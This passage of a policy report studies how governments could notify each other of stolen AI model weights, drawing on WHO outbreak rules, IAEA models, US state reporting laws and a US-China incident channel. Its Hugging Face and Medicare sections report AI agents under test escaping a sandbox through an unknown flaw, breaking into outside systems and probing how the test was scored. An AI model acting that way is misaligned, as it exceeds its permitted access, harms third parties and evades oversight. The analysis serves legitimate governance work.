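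Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, examined 266 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009 and found that non-government sources, such as charities and individual doctors, were the first to report 39 per cent of them publicly. These sources took a median of 23 days from the start of the outbreak, against 33 days for governments. The difference was not statistically significant, which Mondor and colleagues attribute to the small sample, but the gap also shrank to about 5 per cent after they adjusted for region and period. The share of first reports is the stronger finding. If WHO could listen only to governments, it would have missed the first public report of more than a third of these outbreaks.

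WHO now routinely uses its power to question governments. In 2025 it assessed 472 events and confirmed 396, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account by the campaign group Third World Network. WHO sent governments 255 requests for verification, and they answered 61 per cent within the 24 hours the rules allow. About 100 answers were late or missing, and WHO did not explain why in its report. WHO posted updates on 88 events on a secure website that only focal points can read.

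Before a focal point can notify anybody, a clinic or local official must tell the capital. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, reviewed 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median event took six days to detect and was reported to health authorities the same day, but the slowest report took 24 days. The governments chose which events to include, and they most often traced late reports to problems in district or provincial offices.

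Thailand applied the same targets to 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, officials received 73 per cent of the notices on time. About 3 per cent of the events happened in hotels, and none of those met the full set of targets. Hotels have a commercial reason to keep quiet about sick guests, although guests going home before anyone tests them could also explain the result. AI developers are in a similar position, because they see a theft first and lose business if the news gets out.

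### Why focal points are slow

For *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) questioned all 196 focal points in October and November 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, and staff at 121 answered. Most (69 per cent) said they usually notified WHO 24 to 48 hours after deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28 per cent said 48 to 72 hours. The Regulations set a limit of 24 hours, so nearly all reported usually notifying at or after the deadline.

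More than 35 per cent of the officials surveyed needed clearance from other ministries before they could send a notice. Over 10 per cent said their country had no system for keeping its national focal point reachable at all hours, which the rules have required since 2007. When Packer and colleagues asked what affected the timing of a notice, 53 per cent chose concern about how WHO would use the information, for example by passing it to other countries, and 33 per cent chose damage to tourism or trade, the best-known penalty for reporting.

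*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) combined the survey with interviews of 25 focal points, which show what happens during clearance. Some ministries check the facts, while others weigh the harm that a notice might do to the country. Many of the officials who must approve a notice do not know the rules. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that governments broke the rules on purpose, but WHO had commissioned the study, and an official who had helped to hide an outbreak would be unlikely to admit it. Only 5 per cent of those surveyed admitted ever deciding against a notice, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

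Nearly three-quarters of the focal points also contacted their counterparts in other countries directly, at least sometimes, even though they had WHO as a hub. Many said they would like more such contact if WHO organised it.

### COVID-19

On December 30, 2019, the health commission in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. Copies soon circulated online. The next day the commission reported 27 cases in a public statement, which WHO's office in China found on the commission's website. The same day, WHO's system for scanning open sources picked up a post about the outbreak on ProMED, a mailing list for disease reports. WHO therefore learned of COVID-19 from public sources, as Article 9 allows, without a notice from China's focal point.

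WHO asked the Chinese authorities for confirmation on January 1 and again on January 2. The authorities replied on January 3 that there were 44 patients. On January 5 WHO posted the information for all focal points and published it. This worldwide alert came five days after the first public sign, which is fast compared with the outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues studied.

In January 2020, WHO could not get the details it needed about the new coronavirus in China. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome in the first days of the month, but nobody published it until January 11, when a team in Shanghai released it without waiting for official permission. Chinese officials confirmed on January 20 that the virus spread from person to person. The Associated Press later obtained recordings in which WHO officials complained among themselves that China was giving them very little, while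 the organisation praised China in public. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency by January 22, 2020, and that the International Health Regulations slowed its response. The panel also found that most governments waited through February to see what would happen, so earlier notice would not have been enough by itself. It wanted WHO to have the right to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

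### Taiwan outside the hub

Taiwan wrote to WHO on December 31, 2019, about news reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. Its officials later said that the email had warned of spread between people, because it mentioned that patients were in isolation. WHO replied that the email only asked for information. The published text supports WHO on the wording, since it ends by asking for whatever WHO could share. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan the day it sent the email, without waiting for an answer.

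Beijing has held China's seat in WHO since 1972, and Taiwan is not a member. Taiwan has had a contact point for outbreak reports since 2009, and it observed WHO's annual assembly until 2016, when Beijing's objections ended the invitations. WHO counted Taiwan's COVID-19 cases as part of China's. In early 2020 Italy and, briefly, Vietnam included Taiwan when they stopped flights from China, though the island had only a handful of cases.

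A hub for stolen weights inside the UN system would probably exclude Taiwan too. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the island has the engineers and equipment that a thief would want. A direct channel avoids this problem because the United States and Taiwan, despite having no formal diplomatic relations, talk every day through offices that do the work of embassies.

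### Omicron and the price of reporting

South Africa told WHO about a new COVID-19 variant on November 24, 2021, about two weeks after the earliest known sample was taken. Its scientists announced the variant publicly the next day. That evening, Britain said it would stop flights from six countries in southern Africa. WHO named the variant Omicron on November 26 and advised against travel restrictions, but the United States and the European Union announced theirs the same day. The American list of eight countries included Malawi, which had reported no cases of it.

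Dutch researchers then found Omicron in samples from November 19 and 23, so it had reached the Netherlands before South Africa's report. The United States did not add the Netherlands to its travel ban. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". Scientists there warned that the loss of flights would delay the chemicals they needed for testing. The governments that imposed the bans said they wanted time to give people booster vaccinations. That was a reasonable aim, but the bans harmed the country that had raised the alarm. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December.

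Governments had also suffered heavy losses after reporting earlier outbreaks. Foreign governments cut flights and trade after plague appeared in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, and India lost well over a billion dollars by most estimates. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, roughly a third of governments restricted travel more than WHO advised. Governments are supposed to justify such measures to WHO within 48 hours, but face no penalty if they do not.

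Suppose a government would lose *b* by reporting honestly and *c* if others caught it hiding something, and the probability of being caught is *q*. If it cares only about these losses, it will report when *b* is less than *q* × *c*. If *c* is three times *b*, for example, it will report only when the chance of being caught is above one in three. Article 9 encourages reporting by raising *q*, while travel bans discourage it by raising *b*.

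Some statistical evidence suggests that the 2005 reform increased reporting mainly among governments at odds with the United States and its allies, and not among those at odds with China or Russia. One explanation is that the first group expects Western governments to punish it if outside reports expose a cover-up. That is a worry for stolen weights, because the United States would have the most models to lose and has little reason to fear such punishment.

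South Africa kept reporting, and its scientists announced two more variants in the spring of 2022. But one country with a strong tradition of open science is weak evidence of how others would behave, and nobody knows how many reports other governments held back after seeing what happened to South Africa.

### New rules and the American exit

In 2022 the United States proposed deleting the sentence in Article 9 that requires WHO to consult a government before acting on an outside report. Other governments did not agree, and the sentence remains. The amendments governments adopted on June 1, 2024, created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They did not give WHO the powers to publish and investigate that the Independent Panel had recommended, and they added no penalties.

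The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025. Ramakrishnan counts 11 rejections and two reservations. The United States sent its rejection on July 18, 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* quotes the American health secretary and secretary of state as saying the changes "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy". Italy also refused the amendments.

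The United States then left WHO altogether on January 22, 2026. Its health department complained that WHO had praised China's handling of COVID-19 despite evidence of "early underreporting, suppression of information" (Goodman 2026, *Trump administration completes US' split from the World Health Organization*). WHO may have praised China to get access. A hub that cannot compel answers has to stay on good terms with the governments it questions, and other members can take that politeness for bias. A secretariat dealing with both Washington and Beijing over a stolen model would need to stay on good terms with both, and each could take its politeness toward the other for bias.

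When the United States withdrew, WHO lost its largest donor, which had supplied about 18 per cent of its funds. Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*, a Reuters report, says WHO halved its management team and expected to shed about a quarter of its staff by the middle of the year. An oversight committee found that its emergency programme had lost 23 per cent of its staff, by Ramakrishnan's account. The United States lost early-warning data from other countries, and American officials admitted they had not yet settled how to replace it, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. They plan to work through direct agreements with individual countries.

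Within four months, an Ebola outbreak spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo and into a neighbouring country. WHO's director-general told the annual assembly that he had declared an emergency after consulting ministers in both countries, without waiting for his expert committee to meet (Rev, *World Health Assembly in Geneva*). IBTimes UK's *Trump Bans American Disease Specialists From Speaking to WHO* reports that American specialists faced limits on direct contact with their WHO counterparts. The US administration responded that it had agreements with the affected countries.

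American money arrived at least as quickly as in earlier Ebola outbreaks, according to *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF. KFF also found that the United States now works differently with its international partners, and could not yet say how the reorganisation of the American response would turn out. A rich government can evidently use direct channels to respond to an outbreak that everybody knows about, but one outbreak cannot show whether it will hear of the next one as early as before.

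The Holy See and Liechtenstein are parties to the Regulations without being members of WHO. An agreement on stolen weights could likewise separate the duty to warn from membership of the organisation, so that a government that left in a dispute over money or politics would still have to warn others.

### What would carry over to stolen weights

A power like the one in Article 9 of the International Health Regulations would let a hub act on reports from cloud companies, security firms and foreign governments. A hosting company in Frankfurt that found a suspicious file could tell the hub, which could ask the American focal point whether a developer had lost a model. If the focal point did not answer within a day, the hub could also tell the other members that.

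In January 2020 WHO learned of an outbreak from outside reports, but Beijing withheld the details. News of a theft of model weights would often be more useful, even without details. If the developer had been selling access to the stolen model, it has probably published a description of what the model can do, and independent researchers will have tested it. A hospital's security team could then prepare with little more than the model's name. The team would learn much less from the name of an unreleased model, and such a model might well be more dangerous.

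Article 9 of the International Health Regulations would need changes to work for weight thefts. When WHO receives a report of an outbreak, it asks the government of the country where the outbreak is said to be happening. A weight theft involves at least two places, the developer's data centre and wherever the copy is now, and the government of the second may be the thief. The hub should ask the developer's government first and contact the other government only if the first agrees. Some of the hub's sources would be intelligence services, so it would also need to protect sources better than WHO does, which may keep a source confidential only when it can justify doing so.

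False reports would be a bigger problem for a hub handling stolen weights than they are for WHO. Few people gain from inventing an outbreak, and WHO confirmed 84 per cent of the events it assessed in 2025. A rival company could invent a theft to frighten a developer's customers, and a foreign intelligence service could invent one to see how the developer checks its systems. The hub would have to ask for evidence before it questioned anyone, such as a sample of the alleged copy's answers that the developer could compare with its own model's.

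The four questions for assessing an outbreak are easier to adapt. Officials could ask whether the model had dangerous abilities, whether a copy had probably left the developer's control, whether it was likely to cross a border, and whether another state might blame the wrong government for its use. Two yes answers would require a short alert, which the focal point should be able to send without asking other ministries. In Washington, the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce and State Departments would all want to see the alert first, and the survey of focal points suggests that these reviews could make it miss a 24-hour deadline.

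Governments would also need to make honest reporting less damaging to developers. They could promise in advance not to block a developer's services or open an investigation merely because it had reported a theft promptly. The developer could still lose customers, so leaving its name out of the widest alert would help, at least where defenders do not need it. Article 11 of the International Health Regulations, which gives stronger confidentiality to governments that come forward, offers a starting point.

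The American exit from WHO is the hardest problem. WHO lost money and staff, but it kept nearly all the governments that report outbreaks to it. A hub for stolen weights would depend on the United States and China for almost every notice, and if either left, few remaining members would have a frontier model that could be stolen. The hub could still receive third-party reports, because a company in Frankfurt can report a copy of an American model whether or not the United States is a member. But if the United States left, no American official would have a duty to answer the hub's questions.

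## Proposals for an AI secretariat, and how AI incidents were reported in 2026

Most proposals for an international AI body are modeled on the IAEA's inspectors, who check whether governments keep to agreed limits. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. Notifying governments of stolen weights would need something closer to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which gets much less attention in these proposals.

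### Bodies modelled on the IAEA

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five older arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls. Several of its five lessons would apply to a hub, but none of the five is about warning other states of an accident or a theft.

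The first is about who runs the organisation. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. Wasil and colleagues expect an AI body to need a similar compromise. For a hub that handled stolen weights, this would mean more or less permanent seats for the United States and China. The hub could hardly work without them. But a government suspected of a theft might then sit on the board that oversees the staff holding the evidence, so the board would have to stay out of individual cases.

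The Wassenaar Arrangement takes decisions by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists. A hub that needed every member's agreement to change its definition of a reportable model could get stuck too, and AI models change faster than most goods on an export list. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on governments to report on themselves, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying the convention, partly because inspections might reveal companies' proprietary information. A hub for stolen weights would also depend on self-reporting, and developers would have the same objection to inspections.

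The IAEA and the OPCW attract members by helping them with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. Most governments have no frontier models of their own to lose, so they would value the early warnings that a hub for weights could offer. The hub would have much less to offer the two governments that would send nearly all the notices.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on whether an "IAEA for AI" should exist. She examines whether 24 tools the Agency uses to check on nuclear programmes have equivalents for AI. She thinks the easiest to copy is a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard them. An independent research group could build one for AI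 without any government's consent. It might detect a stolen model posted on a forum, much as WHO's scanning picked up the first reports of COVID-19, but it would miss a copy that the thief kept private.

Krawec gives a moderate feasibility rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would publish more than the law requires, including "incident reports and known cases of misuse". This could work for audits and test results, but publication is a poor first step for a theft in progress because the thief can read it too. She gives a low feasibility rating to lists of the hardware in each data centre because no body has the power to demand them. The lists would help investigators find where someone could run a large stolen model.

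The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research group, has made a more modest proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) reported on two online meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, part of a project funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They recommend regular, informal, off-the-record contact between the two groups, hosted by civil society organisations. They do not propose a secretariat or any system for giving notice of stolen weights.

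Their findings do show what a nuclear regulator would want from such a notice. The experts thought frontier models would help an attacker most in choosing a target and planning the attack, by combining scattered public documents about a plant's layout and safety systems. They also warned that plants need their own defences against models whose weights are public, and the same is true for stolen models. A regulator who knew that a model good at such analysis had been stolen could review what the plant had published. Informal contacts might deliver that warning quickly, but nobody would be obliged to send it or to be on call.

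The draft treaty to prevent premature superintelligence goes furthest towards creating a new institution. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Stealing a finished model is neither training nor research, but a duty to report theft would still fit well into such a treaty because its central body would need to be able to keep secrets anyway.

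### The organisation in Shanghai

China has gone beyond proposals. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

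The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. That makes at least 34 governments, fewer than one in five UN members, and the United States is not among them.

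Guterres attended the signing and said in a speech the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. According to RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, it will harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source development. RCC's summary does not include notices of accidents or thefts, but the founding agreement also commits the organisation to making AI safe, and members could add an alert service later.

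WAICO would be poorly suited to handling notices of stolen American models. American officials would not send details of a break-in to a secretariat in Shanghai while they suspect Beijing of involvement in distilling American models, and they could send a short alert to Beijing and Moscow directly. WAICO could be more useful if someone stole a closed Chinese model, because Beijing could use it to warn more than 30 governments at once. However, many of the best-known Chinese models have public weights, so there is no need to steal them.

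### Eight criteria for an international response

A hub also needs a rule for deciding which incidents matter abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew one up from existing AI laws and from rules for epidemics, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An official takes an incident through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
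2. Does existing regulation exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer losing control of its model?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, at one of the top two levels of a five-level scale?
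6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness others share?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means other countries do not need to act. A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if no one has been harmed.

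Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for not waiting until harm occurs. There is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For instance, a developer can see that its weights were stolen, but not what the thief does with them. They cite as a precedent WHO's short list of diseases that must always be reported.

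They then tested the criteria on ten real incidents, asking what officials could have known at each step. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A spying campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude went straight to escalation. In another case, users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image would have reached the threshold, but the fourth criterion let the assessors count them together.

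In one discarded case, OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company did not alert the authorities. The criteria exclude the case because the AI did not cause the shooting, but the company held a warning that others needed, as a company would after a theft of its model weights.

None of the ten incidents was a weight theft, so the test doesn't show how well the third criterion would work for one. The order of the questions could also keep readers from reaching that criterion. If an employee walks out with the weights on a disk, no AI has caused anything, so a literal reader would answer no to the first question and discard the case. A theft from a military laboratory could be discarded at the second question. Gomez and colleagues clearly want stolen weights to trigger escalation, and asking the third question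 first would solve the problem.

The sample is also small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They recommend exercises with outside participants. In a shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado add that escalation rules work only if the people applying them have the necessary data. When weights are stolen, the developer has almost all of that data.

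### The attack on Hugging Face

The first big test of what companies disclose came in July 2026. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such requests and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

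According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press accounts, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on July 16 and said that an autonomous AI agent had conducted the whole attack, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agent was its own.

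News that an AI had attacked a widely used platform was public for five days before anyone outside OpenAI could be sure who was behind it. People could easily have suspected criminals or a foreign intelligence service. The delay did no known diplomatic damage, but after an attack on a power grid, five days would be long enough for a government to accuse the wrong country.

OpenAI published its finding one day after making it. A hub probably could not have improved on that, because the public statement reached every government at once. Most of the delay came earlier, before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Hugging Face's statement may have helped OpenAI find out, which is a reason to notify the possible sources of an incident as well as its possible victims.

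The early accounts also needed correcting. In July, outsiders believed that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A first notice of a weight theft would probably contain similar mistakes, so recipients would need a way to receive corrections. The 1986 nuclear convention similarly requires states to supplement their first message.

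### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal, an incident AFP mentioned in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agents reportedly got in on June 18, and OpenAI reportedly discovered this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

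| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | July 20 | August |
| OpenAI discloses it | July 21, to the public | September 10, to Canberra |
| From first access to disclosure | 10 days | 84 days |
| From learning to disclosure | 1 day | 10 to 40 days |

The last figure for the Medicare case is a range because OpenAI could have made the discovery on any day in August. Even the shortest possible delay, 10 days, is more than three times the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow for reports. The delay would meet California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI made the discovery on or after August 26. These deadlines are all for reports to American state authorities, and none clearly applied.

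OpenAI had a reason to act faster on the Hugging Face incident, because the victim had already gone public and investigators were looking for the culprit. If Canberra had not noticed the access on its own, OpenAI faced no such pressure there. This fits the pattern seen in nuclear accidents and epidemics, where concealment is less attractive when others are likely to find out. But two incidents at one company are weak evidence. OpenAI may also have needed weeks to establish what its agents had done in June, particularly while it was investigating the July attack.

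Other developers then found incidents of their own. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The timing suggests that the Hugging Face disclosure may have led others to check their records. A notice of one weight theft could also prompt other developers to check, and they might find that the same thief had broken into their systems.

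A theft of weights would be harder to report than either of these incidents, neither of which involved stolen weights. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew whom to warn because the agents had entered a particular government's website, so it needed no hub and no help from Washington. A developer whose weights are stolen has no particular foreign victim to call, and the risk may lie in any country. In the Hugging Face case, the victim could detect and describe the attack. In a weight theft, the victim is the developer, which has more to lose by reporting it, and a foreign hosting company that notices an unusual file may not realise that it is stolen.

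### What companies must report

Arnold and Llerena concluded that American state law had arguably not required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three of these, including weight theft, require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

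Whether the attack meets each part of that fourth definition is debatable. The agents bypassed restrictions, but they may not have hidden anything. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not whether they would attack a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need a report before they could answer such questions. They want the law to cover model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed.

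Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the same attack would probably have counted as a loss of control and gone straight to international escalation. An incident could therefore be serious enough for several governments to coordinate over without the company having to report it at home.

California, like New York, narrowed its bill after considering a broader reporting duty. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition for thefts to late amendments. Gomez and colleagues describe California's condition as death, injury or property damage, but they cite the law's whistleblower provisions. The section that requires developers to report does not mention property damage in the text on AGORA.

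The California law has other gaps that matter for theft. It requires reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and encourages them for smaller ones, which could include a compact model built for hacking. The duty falls on the developer, so a cloud company that hosts the weights and notices the theft doesn't have to report it. A report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. That might be enough for a short alert abroad but not for a takedown.

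Two of its provisions are worth copying. The first lets members of the public, such as a cloud company or a researcher, report incidents too. The state's emergency office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the others. The second exempts reports from California's public records law, so a developer can file one without expecting it to appear in the press.

Reports may then not reach the federal government, because California's officials need not pass them on. Arnold and Llerena criticise rules in some states, including Illinois, that restrict the sharing of what officials learn about companies' internal use of their models. The federal government would be the one to notify other governments, so a report that stays with a state cannot help anyone abroad.

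Gomez and colleagues read nearly all of the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident as requiring harm, which leaves the voluntary Code of Practice as the clearer basis for reporting a theft. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. An American company that had signed the code might thus report a theft to the EU. If the EU had such an agreement with the United States, it could then tell the US government before any American law required the company to report the theft.

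A hub can only relay the notices that governments send it, so much depends on whether developers and governments report thefts in the first place. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose developers tell their government about half of the thefts they discover, and the government tells other countries about half of those. A flawless hub would then deliver notices of 25 per cent of discovered thefts, and a hub that lost one message in ten would deliver 22.5 per cent. If a law raised the developers' share to 90 per cent, even the faulty hub would deliver about 40 per cent.

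Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome for companies. During an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice and add a fuller report afterwards. The law could protect trade secrets and allow companies to combine or anonymise their reports of less urgent incidents. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because, for most types of AI incident, only the developer can see the danger early, and it has the least incentive to report it.

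### Washington and Beijing on global bodies

President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he has repeatedly argued that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

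At the same meeting, Xi instead called for AI to remain under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Xi also asked the two countries to coordinate against security risks and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account describes no specific safety mechanism.

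Trump was objecting to regulation, and a hub that only passes on warnings would not regulate anyone. The United States also remains a party to the 1986 nuclear convention, and it agreed in September to open a channel with Beijing for AI incidents. His administration might therefore accept a hub limited to relaying warnings. It would probably reject one that could question governments about outside reports, as WHO can, since Washington rejected the latest changes to WHO's rules as a threat to its sovereignty.

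China's support for global bodies has required little of it so far. WAICO's published functions do not oblige Beijing to disclose a theft or an accident, and Xi made his appeal in general terms. A better test of China's position would be whether Beijing accepted a rule requiring it to report the loss of a Chinese model within a fixed number of hours.

Four days before the summit, the United States had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* does not mention any duty for them to report thefts to one another. The group could become an allies-only channel for notices, but its membership reflects supply chains more than established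 intelligence sharing. It does not include Canada or New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes, or any EU member.

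## The US-China channel for AI incidents, 2026

Nearly every notice of stolen weights would come from the United States or China, so a line between their governments matters more than any other direct channel. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set one up for AI incidents. By early December neither had announced that the line was open or what would count as an incident.

### From Geneva to New York

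American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

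President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but Washington published nothing equivalent at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said the two sides would probably start discussing it within four to eight weeks. This account comes from Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), a preview of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

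Bessent's protocol would have come closer to covering weight theft than anything the two governments have announced since, because stealing the weights is the most direct way for a criminal group to get a closed model it can run on its own machines. It is unclear what happened to the protocol. In September, about four months after the summit, senior officials held their first AI talks since the two leaders met, and the outcome both governments published that month mentions neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Officials may have made the idea part of the incident channel or dropped it.

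On September 20 Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press story *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington had kept its controls on chip exports out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

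A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open an "incident line" for AI security incidents, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed on September 24 that the two sides had held an AI dialogue, and placed it under the existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's statement did not mention an incident line.

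### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. The White House published its account on September 25 and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI from both.

| | White House, September 25 | State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
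| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two accounts match closely, which makes this the firmest commitment the governments have made on the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that they agreed to use the term. Neither the Chinese text nor the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses it.

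The difference probably doesn't matter for a telephone call, since American officials clearly mean any AI, but it could matter in a written agreement. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting the theft of an ordinary frontier model could cite that meaning. The two governments would need a definition that means the same thing in both languages.

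Both texts record an agreement to establish a channel, but neither gives a date for opening it. On September 25, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published a commentary on the summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Its summary says the leaders finished "without a formal AI agreement", which still seems fair, since both texts are press statements.

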